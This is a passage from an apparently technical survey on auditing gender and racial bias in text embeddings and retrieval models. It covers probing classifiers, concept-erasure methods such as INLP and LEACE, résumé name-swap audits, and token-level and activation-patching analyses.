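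These checks are the best evidence that association scores measure something real, because chance or a lucky choice of template is unlikely to produce such results. But the strength of the relationship varies between studies. The correlation of 0.90 in Caliskan and colleagues' study means that women's share of an occupation accounts for 81% of the variation in the scores, compared with 46% in Garg and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may come from the choice of occupations. Caliskan and colleagues needed single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out occupations that they could not shorten. Agreement with census figures also does not validate a score for every purpose, because associations measured in word vectors often correlate only weakly with results in the tasks that use the vectors.

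## Whether a vector reveals a person's group

An association test averages over lists of words, but an employer that searches CVs by embedding may need to know whether a program could tell from a single CV's vector that a woman wrote it. Researchers test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the writer's group from the vectors. They call the group information a probe can recover "leakage", especially when someone has tried to remove it by deleting names and pronouns.

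### Training a probe and checking it

An auditor first embeds texts by people whose gender is on record, leaving the embedding model itself unchanged, and sets some of the people aside for testing. The probe learns from the rest. The simplest kind, logistic regression, computes

p(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the embedding. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the women's vectors and low for the men's. This is a linear probe, because w · x is a weighted sum of the coordinates. A neural network with a hidden layer can also use combinations of coordinates that no weighted sum captures. Either kind of probe should be judged by its results on the people set aside. All of a person's documents must be on the same side of the split, or the probe may score well by using features specific to that person instead of the group.

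If half of the CVs are by women, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. But if 80% are by men, a probe that always predicts "man" is 80% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman's CV a higher score than a randomly chosen man's. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing, whatever the proportions, and 1 for a perfect probe.

A high score can also reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on vectors from ELMo, a contextual model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and, for comparison, a random label that the word kept wherever it occurred. A probe can predict the random labels only by memorizing each word's label. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

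| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorizing, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to this one. It points out that "love" would always be a noun or always be a verb under the control labels, and that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task unlike natural language.

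Control labels are less informative in an audit of CVs than in tests on words, where the same words turn up again in the test sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the method more loosely as giving the inputs random labels. But if each person appears only once, no probe could predict a random label for someone it has never seen, so every probe would score near chance. Shuffled labels can still show how far above an AUC of 0.5 a probe can score by chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them this way for two sets of images. Its probes had to exceed an AUC of 0.523 on a large set of faces, but 0.578 on a smaller set of chest X-rays in which the attribute was rare.

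### Removing the gender direction left gender readable

Bolukbasi and colleagues' remedy for bias in word vectors was to subtract the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along the bias direction g. If g has length 1, the new vector is

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The word's dot product with g is exactly zero, so it has no direct bias left by their measure. They also adjusted the gendered pairs so that "nurse" was equally close to both members of each pair. The altered vectors did as well as the originals on standard tests of word similarity. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues instead trained GloVe vectors so that most gender information would end up in the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

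Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both sets of vectors. They left out words that are gendered by definition and used the original vectors to find the words that leaned most strongly male or female. They then sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters, using only the altered vectors and no gender labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the original leanings. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and applied it to 4,000 others. Finally, they counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbors had originally leaned male and correlated that count with the occupation's original leaning.

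| Test | Original word2vec | Gender direction removed | Ordinary GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of occupations with their neighbors | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Subtracting the gender direction from a 300-dimensional embedding changes a word's similarity to "he" and "she" but hardly changes its similarity to most other words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". According to Gonen and Goldberg, the gender direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

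The first two tests probably overstate the problem, because they use only the most extreme words. The female end of the list includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any good embedding would cluster because their meanings are related. The result for occupations is harder to dismiss. A hiring model that learns from biased decisions to mark down "receptionist" would probably mark down "caregiver" too, even though neither word leans towards "she" any more.

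### What later erasure methods guarantee

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-picked direction with directions that a classifier finds. Its method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction the classifier relied on from every vector, and repeats with a new classifier until accuracy is no better than chance. After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions taken from pairs like "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7%.

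Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the final vectors have no component along any direction the procedure found. An auditor has to train another linear classifier to find out whether it can still recover gender. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, and a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The neighbors of occupations also stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.852 before the procedure and 0.734 after. Yet WEAT no longer found a significant gender association with career, math or science words, so an auditor who ran only that test would have passed these vectors.

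Repeated projections can do unnecessary damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, with fewer changes to the nearest neighbors of other words. *LEACE* (2023) explains why one can be enough. It proves that a linear probe can learn nothing about group membership if and only if every group has the same mean vector. A linear probe's average score for a group is simply its score for the group's mean vector, so when the means coincide, training can't do better than giving everyone the same probability. The method, least-squares concept erasure, equalizes the means with the formula

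r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the embeddings. W rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, P picks out the part that varies with group membership, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups this removes one dimension. Of all linear edits (with a constant added) that equalize the means, it changes the vectors least.

Vectors can reveal a person's group even when both groups have the same mean. Suppose the men's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 0), so logistic regression does no better than guessing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A straight line placed by hand can also get three of the four right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the convex losses that training minimizes, not about accuracy.

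The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs from four models, for 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, as guaranteed. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.538 to 0.554 and neural networks 0.863 to 0.903. These attributes are not sensitive. However, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes also recovered some demographic information from chest X-ray embeddings after LEACE. In that study, though, the researchers had fitted the eraser on all records, including those of the test patients.

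Another problem arises when group membership is related to the task. In the X-rays that He and colleagues studied, about 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. A useful linear score for collapsed lungs will therefore be higher on average for images with tubes. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, but it can do so only by distorting scores among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUC of a linear detector of collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and patients with tubes became harder to diagnose than those without. A probe given the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771. He and colleagues prove that if task and attribute are associated, no embedding that keeps a linear signal for the task can hide the attribute from linear probes both overall and within each diagnosis.

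The proposed alternative, erasing the attribute within each diagnosis, restored the detector's AUC to 0.865 and left leakage within diagnoses at 0.767, about the same as with LEACE. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found the same tension with a different method on Adult, a standard dataset. Hiding the protected attribute overall cut a linear probe's AUC from 0.93 to 0.56, but a probe still reached 0.85 within one outcome class. Hiding it within classes lowered the AUC within that class to 0.56 and raised the overall AUC to 0.61.

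The same thing may explain a disappointing result for biographies. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's vectors and measured how much more often a classifier recognized the true profession for one gender than for the other. The typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158. As Ravfogel and colleagues warn, gender can still be readable among nurses even when it is unreadable across all biographies, and a refitted classifier can use what remains.

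### CVs without names or pronouns

Deleting the obvious cues before embedding a text can make a person's gender harder to predict without hiding it completely. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, July 2026) tested this with nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, on 24,000 synthetic CVs balanced by gender. Each CV had a short biography in an original version and a scrubbed version without names, pronouns or titles. A neural network predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.969 to 0.995 from the original biographies and 0.745 to 0.802 from the scrubbed ones.

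The network also received structured data such as education and experience, so the embeddings may not account for all of the remaining accuracy. Accuracy was highest with text-embedding-3-large (0.802), followed by BERT (0.774). With 4,800 test CVs, the standard error of each figure is about 0.006, so text-embedding-3-large's lead is probably real, but the ranking of the other models is unreliable. Averaged GloVe vectors, which ignore word order, still gave 0.757. Most of the remaining cues are therefore probably in the choice of words, and filtering out a list of names and pronouns will not remove them.

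Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys then trained networks to score applicants, using scores that the dataset's creators had deliberately biased against women. In half of the runs they added adversarial training, in which a second part of the network is trained to predict gender from the shared internal representation, while that representation is adjusted to make the prediction fail. They compared each network's top 100 applicants with the 100 best by the unbiased scores. The recall gap is the difference between the share of the men among these 100 best applicants that the network found and the share of the women.

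| Biographies | Training | Smaller gender's number in the top 100 ÷ larger gender's | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 0.235–0.333 | 0.486–0.627 |
| Original | adversarial | 0.351–0.695 | 0.190–0.449 |
| Scrubbed | ordinary | 0.667–0.923 | 0.089–0.209 |
| Scrubbed | adversarial | 0.639–0.887 | 0.111–0.252 |

(The paper prints a gap of 0.486 for BERT with adversarial training on original biographies, but the two recalls beside it differ by 0.449.)

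Scrubbing helped more than adversarial training, even though it left gender fairly easy to detect. Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text narrowed the recall gap for five models and widened it for four. These changes involve few applicants. The recalls are consistent with a list of 49 men and 51 women, so one applicant shifts a recall by about 0.02. BERT's gap grew from 0.150 to 0.232 even though the network found one more of the best women, because it also found five more of the best men.

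Adversarial training should also be checked with a newly trained classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg in which new classifiers could often extract an attribute that such training had apparently hidden.

### Readable and used

In the toy retriever, the profiles (4, 3, 1) for a male chief executive and (4, 3, −1) for a woman tied for the query (3, 4, 0), because that query gives no weight to the third coordinate, which reveals gender. Suppose a company trains a model on its past ratings of applicants. A fair rating would have been the sum of the first two coordinates, but the raters added a point for men and subtracted one for women. A linear model with weights (1, 1, 1) reproduces these ratings exactly. It gives the two profiles that tied in the search different scores, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 for the man and 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 for the woman.

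Experiments with real models confirm that information can be present without being useful for the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes read the tense of new sentences from the models' vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a case in which training stops a model from using color to recognize digits but leaves color fully readable in its representation.

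Isley, Gaebler and Goel worked out how much of the bias in past ratings gets through. In May 2026, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They embedded the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts with text-embedding-3-large, and a linear model predicted gender from the vectors with an AUC of 99.6%. They then took the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth and added an artificial bias, raising men's scores by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. For a model that predicts the biased scores as well as the vectors allow, they prove that

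bias = baseline + 2b × Δ

The bias is the average difference in predicted score between male and female versions of the same application. The baseline is the difference unbiased scores would give, and Δ is how much switching between the two versions changes the probability of "male" that a model would infer from the vector. In the toy example, b is 1, Δ is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the difference is 2. In the real applications, Δ was 0.91 and the baseline was −0.64, a slight advantage for women. With b = 1, the formula predicts an advantage for men of about 1.2 points. At b = 2.5, admitting the top 20% let in almost no women.

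The formula assumes that the bias depends only on gender. If raters also undervalued public service, for example, a model could learn that bias without using gender.

Redacting names, pronouns, family roles and gendered organizations lowered the AUC for predicting gender only to 81.3%. Redaction makes the male and female versions of an application identical, so a swap test would find no bias. But the model can still learn biased scores through the remaining cues. Isley and colleagues also tried making every feature uncorrelated with gender. This pushes the share of women admitted towards their share of applicants, which penalizes women if they are the stronger applicants on average. The researchers warn that it might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

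Their own method starts with what admissions officers look for, rather than starting with everything in the text and removing gender. They drew up 396 features, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a recommendation, and had a language model score each application on them. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, look for features inside an existing embedding. The rubric embeddings built from these scores predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%. Models trained on them had almost no bias in the swap test at any level of b, and they admitted the highest-scoring and most gender-balanced classes of all the methods.

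The comparison somewhat favors the rubric, because the researchers built it from the scoring guide used for the scores they treated as true. But the rubric also selected students with higher first-year grades than ordinary embeddings did, which is more independent evidence. When the researchers biased the scores towards economics, business and engineering majors, who were mostly men, the rubric models learned to overvalue those majors. With a large enough bias, the classes they selected scored lower than those selected with ordinary embeddings. Swapping gender cues did not reveal this bias, because it depended on a student's major, which is a legitimate feature.

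### Should embeddings contain group information at all?

The admissions formula is a good reason to treat any readable group information as a risk. The publisher of an embedding model can't know which past decisions someone will later train on, and Δ is already large before anyone adds biased labels. When an organization shares vectors of personal records, reading group information from them can itself be a harm. For example, a chest tube reveals a patient's treatment history, so a hospital that shares X-ray embeddings for diagnosis may disclose that history even if no model ever uses it.

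Some uses, however, need group information. Isley and colleagues mention medical risks that differ between groups and affirmative action, where the decision-maker wants to consider group membership. Erasure can also make predictions worse. *FairSplit* (2026) notes that when group information is completely removed, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in how common the outcome is in each group. If 30% of men and 10% of women have a disease, a model that can't tell them apart must flag the same share of both. If it flags 20% of each group, it wrongly clears at least 10% of the men and wrongly flags at least 10% of the women.

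For a general-purpose embedding model, the case for keeping group information seems stronger than the case for erasing it. Erasing it prevents later users, including a doctor who needs it, from choosing whether to use it, and the methods so far leave much of it readable to a neural network anyway. If the information stays, whoever trains a model on past human decisions is responsible for handling it. They have little reason to start with a vector that reveals gender almost perfectly if a list of relevant qualifications would be enough.

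## How retrieval scores change when only a name or group word changes

A vector that reveals a person's group does not necessarily change their place in a search, so an auditor has to test the scores as well. The usual test is a counterfactual swap. The auditor changes only a name or group word in a text, embeds both versions and compares their similarity to the same query. If s(q, d) is the similarity between query q and document d, and d′ is the document after the swap, then

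score shift = s(q, d′) − s(q, d)

rank displacement = rank of d′ − rank of d

A positive rank displacement means the document moved down the list. When the query in the toy retriever leaned slightly male, replacing the man's profile with the woman's gave a score shift of −0.08 and a rank displacement of 0 or 1, depending on the next document's score. The same score shift can move an applicant down many more places in a long list, where dozens of documents may have nearly equal scores.

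### From employers to search engines

Economists tested employers by changing only the name on a résumé long before anyone tried a similar test on retrievers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they gave one résumé, chosen at random, an African American name and the other a White name. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, the same advantage as eight more years of experience.

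Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so differences between the résumés can't explain the gap. But a name can convey more than race. They picked names that were distinctive of one group in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped "Maurice" and "Jerome", which were distinctively African American in the records but which many respondents didn't identify that way. To check whether employers were reacting to social class, they compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had given their children these names, and found little relationship.

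Like a hiring audit, an audit of a retriever swaps the names on résumés, but no employer is involved, so it cannot measure missed interviews. A program can, however, try every name on every résumé, so the auditor can compare the same résumé's scores for the same job under different names.

### Searching a pile of résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, applied the method to three embedding models built on Mistral-7B: E5-mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. These were the best large open models for retrieval in April 2024, but newer ones have since replaced them. The data were 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. The researchers put a name at the top of each résumé, always with the surname Williams, and used 120 first names in total. For each job description, they selected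 the 10% of named résumés with the highest cosine similarity to it, then used a chi-square test to check whether the groups were equally represented. Each comparison involved 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation.

| First group vs second group | First preferred | Second preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White vs Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male vs female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
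| White male vs White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female vs Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female vs Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male vs Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Black men's names did worst, losing to White men's in every test. Male names won 14 of the 27 tests overall, but only 5 when all the names were White and 4 when all were Black. Some of this mismatch could arise because each comparison takes its top 10% from a different pool, but the overall preference for men is still uncertain.

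These percentages show how often tests were significant, not how large a group's advantage was. Suppose a search selects 160 résumés, 90 with White names and 70 with Black names. The chi-square statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected for each group, which gives 100/80 + 100/80 = 2.5. That is below 3.84, the threshold for significance with two groups. If an auditor pools ten searches with the same split, the advantage is the same size, but the counts are 900 and 700 and the statistic is 25, which is highly significant.

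In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. When they tested one job posting at a time, the top résumés were significantly uneven across groups in 3.66% of cases on average. When they pooled the postings for each occupation, as Wilson and Caliskan had done, the figure rose to 30.68%. They attribute the rise mostly to the sensitivity of the test.

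Their own measure, exclusion, is the share of résumés in the top n that drop out after a swap, which is closer to what an applicant would experience. When the researchers changed names across gender or race, an average of 46% of résumés fell out of the top five. Changing names within a group, such as from one White woman's name to another's, had a very similar effect, so the 46% is not by itself evidence of severe discrimination. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's model drop 73% of its top five. A résumé in the top five can only stay or fall, and it may have got there partly because its exact wording happened to match the job posting, which almost any edit can undo.

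A difference between the two directions of a name swap is better evidence of bias than the amount of change, because general instability can't easily explain it. With Mistral's model, 63% of résumés left the top five when a male name became female, but only 28% did when a female name became male. The other three models were more likely to drop a résumé when a female name became male. For race, those three were more sensitive to changes from White to Black names than the reverse. Mistral's model was again the exception, so a result for one embedding model is weak evidence about another.

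*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models that answer yes or no to an applicant. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, favored White and male applicants. Claude 3 Haiku was 5.8 percentage points more likely to accept women than men. This task differs from embedding, so the results don't show how current embedding models behave, but they are a good reason not to assume that the preferences of 2024 persist.

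### The same story with a different name

A name can also distort similarity scores for texts that aren't applications. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compares three versions of a two-sentence story. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. Of 14 embedding models, 13 rated the two Alejandro stories as more similar than the two stories in which the bird is fed. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large gave the Alejandro pair a score of 0.808 and the feeding pair 0.741.

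To test longer texts, Manchanda and Shivaswamy took summaries of films and books and made 20 versions of each, replacing the names of people and countries at random. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of versions. If a model ignored names, the average would be 1. For films, it ranged from 0.681 for a small search model to 0.885 for Google's Gemini embedding. They call Gemini the least biased, but its similarity score was 0.848 even for the two Alejandro stories with opposite endings, so an average of 0.885 for versions of the same plot is weaker evidence of low bias than it seems.

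To fix this, they have a language model delete the names before embedding. They tested this on ten sets of short texts, each containing a query, a paraphrase with different names, and a false match with the same names but a different meaning. For text-embedding-3-large, the AUC for telling paraphrases from false matches was 0.21 with names and 1.00 without them. After deletion, the AUC was at least 0.94 for every model. Because the false matches were built to mislead, 0.21 doesn't estimate how often an ordinary search goes wrong. In a more natural test on 1,600 machine-written summaries, deleting names improved the rank correlation with human ratings for 13 of the 14 models, always by less than 0.1. For the other model, Voyage's, the correlation fell from 0.359 to 0.322.

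Whether this sensitivity to names is a semantic bias depends on the use. Someone looking for stories with a similar plot wants names ignored, but someone looking for news about a particular politician does not. Manchanda and Shivaswamy accept that deleting names is wrong for searches like the latter. In hiring, deleting names would only partly remove the bias. They instruct the language model to keep "he" and "she", and a probe can often predict gender from CVs even after both names and pronouns are removed.

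### What else changes with a name

Swaps are hard to interpret mainly because a new name also changes the spelling, the number of tokens and how often the word appeared in the model's training data. Models usually represent a common name as one token and split a rarer one into pieces. In the United States, these properties correlate with race. In one audit, 16 of 18 Black names needed more than one token, compared with 8 of 18 White names.

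Wilson and Caliskan found that name frequency could reverse their main result. In the first set of names, White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large public collection of text as the corresponding Black names, in line with the two groups' shares of the population. When the researchers replaced the White names with ones about as common as the Black names, 51.9% of the 27 tests favored Black names and 22.2% favored White names.

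The first set of names comes closer to what real Black applicants would experience from a search tool, because their names tend to be rarer in the training text. The second set is better for finding out whether the model responds to race itself. A developer who wants to fix the tool needs both sets, while an employer who wants to know whether it disadvantages Black applicants needs the first, even if rarity turns out to be the cause.

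Matching names on frequency can introduce other differences. To find White names as rare as the Black ones, the researchers had to use "Ethel", "Mildred" and "Wilbert", which suggest elderly people. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked small text-generating models which of two names fitted a sentence better. Most models tended to choose names popular in the 1980s over names from the 2010s, and common names over less common ones. The number of tokens made no visible difference. Embedding models may behave differently, but age is a plausible alternative explanation for any result that depends on such a list.

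The frequency counts are rough. "May" appears 281 million times in the collection, mostly as a verb or a month rather than a woman's name. The fixed surname causes another problem. "John Williams" appears 643,330 times, presumably often in texts about the film composer, and "Mohammad Williams" appears three times. Swapping them therefore compares a famous name with one that is probably almost absent from the model's training data.

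### Splitting a score into query tokens

One way to investigate a score shift is to find out which part of the calculation moved. This is possible with ColBERT, a retriever that keeps a vector for every token instead of one vector for the whole text. For each token in the query, ColBERT finds the most similar token in the document. It then adds up these best matches:

S(Q, D) = sum over i of cᵢ(Q, D), where cᵢ(Q, D) = max over j of (qᵢ · dⱼ)

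Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ that of the j-th document token. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, defines the token contribution disparity (TCD) as the change in one of these terms between two versions of a document, A and B:

TCDᵢ = cᵢ(Q, A) − cᵢ(Q, B)

The disparities for individual terms add up exactly to the difference in score. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a short profile scored 2.474 with the name Neha and 2.724 with Jasmine, a difference of −0.250. This total doesn't show that terms moved in opposite directions. The term for "doctor" was 0.011 higher for Neha, while the term for "who" was 0.030 lower. The rest of the difference came from other positions.

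Changing a name can change the term for "who" in the score even when "who" isn't matched with the name. The name changes the vectors of the words around it, and those words then match the query differently. In a subset of the tests, words like "who" and "is" had their best match on the name less than 1% of the time.

Kong crossed 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 profile templates, for a total of 55,440 swaps. Function tokens ("who", "is", "an" and the question mark) moved 1.44 times as much on average as content words. Most of that difference came from one content word, "experienced", whose term was unusually stable. Function tokens moved only 1.14 times as much as the name of the profession, so the result is not strong evidence that bias enters through words irrelevant to the job.

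A smaller set of tests compared name changes with other edits. Score sensitivity is the absolute difference between the two scores divided by their average, so a value of 0.1 means the scores differ by a tenth of their average.

| What changed | Example | Tests | Mean score sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Emily → Lakisha | 280 | 0.114 |
| Name replaced by an invented string | Emily → Zephyrox | 280 | 0.137 |
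| Institution | Harvard → Stanford | 120 | 0.047 |
| Adjective | dedicated → committed | 48 | 0.034 |
| Number | ten → fifteen | 280 | 0.015 |

Changing a name moved the score much more than changing the other ordinary words in the table, but using an invented string, which belongs to no social group, moved it at least as much. Unfamiliar spelling alone could therefore produce shifts as large as those seen for names, though this doesn't prove that it did. "Lakisha" may move the score through its association with Black women and "Zephyrox" through its strangeness, with the two effects similar in size by coincidence. Each kind of edit was also tested on only five pairs. Because score sensitivity ignores direction, the table can't show whether either racial group's scores rose.

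Kong tried to separate the explanations by using the other 59 names in the study to predict each name's effect on the score. For the function tokens, the table gives R², the share of the variation between names that each predictor explained.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Race and gender group | 0.109 |
| Gender alone | 0.143 |
| Sequences of one to three letters | 0.128 |
| Letters and groups together | 0.186 |

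Group labels predict better than chance how a name will affect scores, even for names that were not in the predictor's training data, and spelling predicts this about as well. Group labels and spelling overlap, so a predictor given only one can pick up information about the other. For example, many women's names end in "a". The study did not test whether the differences between predictors were larger than chance would produce. The result is compatible with a social cause, a spelling cause or both.

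The scores also depend on details of the software. An earlier version of the audit accidentally left out ColBERT's last layer, which shortens each vector from 768 numbers to 128. Restoring it raised the average sensitivity in the main tests from 0.030 to 0.097. The corrected version still formats text differently from the official ColBERT software, so the figures may not hold for a search engine that uses ColBERT in the standard way.

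In a simulation of rankings, Kong gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then changed it to another name for all of them. The top candidate changed in 17% of pools of 10 and in 45.5% of pools of 50, where the average candidate moved about four places. No group could gain from this, because everyone had the same name before and after. But it is a problem for employers who replace every applicant's name with a neutral placeholder, because the order of the candidates may depend on which placeholder they pick.

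### Where the gender signal travels

ColBERT's terms show where the final score changed but not how the model computed it. Chen and colleagues looked inside five retrievers that represent each text as one vector. They used Grep-BiasIR, a dataset of 118 search queries that don't mention gender. Each query comes with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version. For "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document explains why nursing is a great career choice "for men", "for women" or "for you".

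The male versions tended to score higher than the female ones, and both tended to score lower than the neutral ones. It may be partly legitimate for neutral versions to score higher, because an article addressed to one gender answers a general question slightly less well. Comparing the male and female versions is therefore the fairer test of bias.

To find out which parts of a model produce the difference, the researchers used activation patching:

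1. They ran the lower-scoring version through the model and recorded its score.
2. They ran the higher-scoring version and saved the numbers the model computed at each layer and token.
3. They ran the lower-scoring version again, but overwrote the numbers at one place with the saved ones.

If the score rises towards that of the other version, that place carries some of the difference. The effect of a patch is

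effect = (patched score − low score) / √(1 + (high score − low score)²)

Under this formula, the effect of a complete patch is always below 1, although Chen and colleagues describe an effect of 1 as accounting for the whole difference. If the two scores differ by 2, the effect is 2/√5 = 0.89, and if they differ by 0.1, it is about 0.10. A small effect may therefore reflect a small difference in score rather than an unimportant part of the model.

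The gendered words had an effect from the start, before the model had combined them with anything else. In retrievers that represent a text by the final vector of a special token at its beginning, the effect faded from the gendered words in the later layers and appeared at the special token. In retrievers that average all tokens, it stayed on the gendered words, which contribute to the average directly.

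A related method, path patching, follows the signal from one component to another. In four of the five models, the effect was mostly in a few attention heads in the last two layers, while in the fifth, MiniLM, it was spread over more heads. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with its average, the score differences shrank, except for the largest ones between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases the neutral word usually appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?" The neutral version scored higher because it repeated a search term, and the same heads carried that signal.

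The researchers then tried to steer the models' behavior. They subtracted the average activation for one gender from that for the other, multiplied the difference by a number between −5 and 5, and added the result while the model was running. At the late attention heads, this worked as intended, with one sign raising the scores of female versions relative to male ones and the other lowering them. At the input embeddings, both signs shrank the gap towards zero. The researchers leave open the possibility that the vector acted there as noise that drowned out the gendered word. A simple shift along a scale from male to female should have had opposite effects with opposite signs.

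Steering the late heads gives more control, but the tests used 100 documents and measured only the differences in score between versions, so they cannot show whether the retriever still found the right documents. The study also removed cases where the gendered term was a proper name. The model may process names the same way, but these results cannot establish that.

### Controls and repeated templates

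An audit of names needs to swap names within a group as well as between groups. If replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" lowers a résumé's score by 0.03 on average, and replacing "Emily" with White women's names as rare as "Lakisha" lowers it by 0.02, only the remaining 0.01 might reflect racial bias. The auditor should record whether each swap raises or lowers the score, because a model that reacts strongly to all names may still favor no group. Harmless edits to spacing or spelling show how much irrelevant changes move the ranking.

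A version without any name is another useful baseline, because comparing only the named versions could miss a penalty they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used this baseline in an audit of text-generating models that rate résumés. One model rated an underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name.

Changing only the name may also understate the effect of group membership. When Seshadri and colleagues added awards, clubs and volunteer work that fitted the person's background, exclusion rose by 16 percentage points for changes from White to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to White. These additions make the résumés more realistic but less alike, so a difference in score may partly reflect the experience the activities suggest.

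Someone should also read the edited texts. In the earlier version of Kong's audit, the program that replaced "ten" with "fifteen" also turned "extensive" into "exfifteensive". As a result, 80 of the 120 tests in the number condition compared a real word with a nonsense string.

Repeated templates can inflate significance here as they did in SEAT, the association test for sentences. The 55,440 swaps reuse the same 60 names, 33 professions and 14 templates. Each pair of names appears in 33 × 14 = 462 tests, whose results are likely to be similar. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

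effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of tests, m is the number per pair and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between pairs. Even if ρ were only 0.1, the 55,440 tests would be worth about 1,180 independent ones. The reuse of templates and professions, and of names in several pairs, reduces the number further.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for this. The program draws whole name pairs or whole templates at random, with repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times to measure how much the result varies. The 95% interval for the ratio of 1.44 ran from 1.42 to 1.47 when Kong treated each combination of a name pair and a profession as a unit, and from 1.28 to 1.61 with the 14 templates as units.

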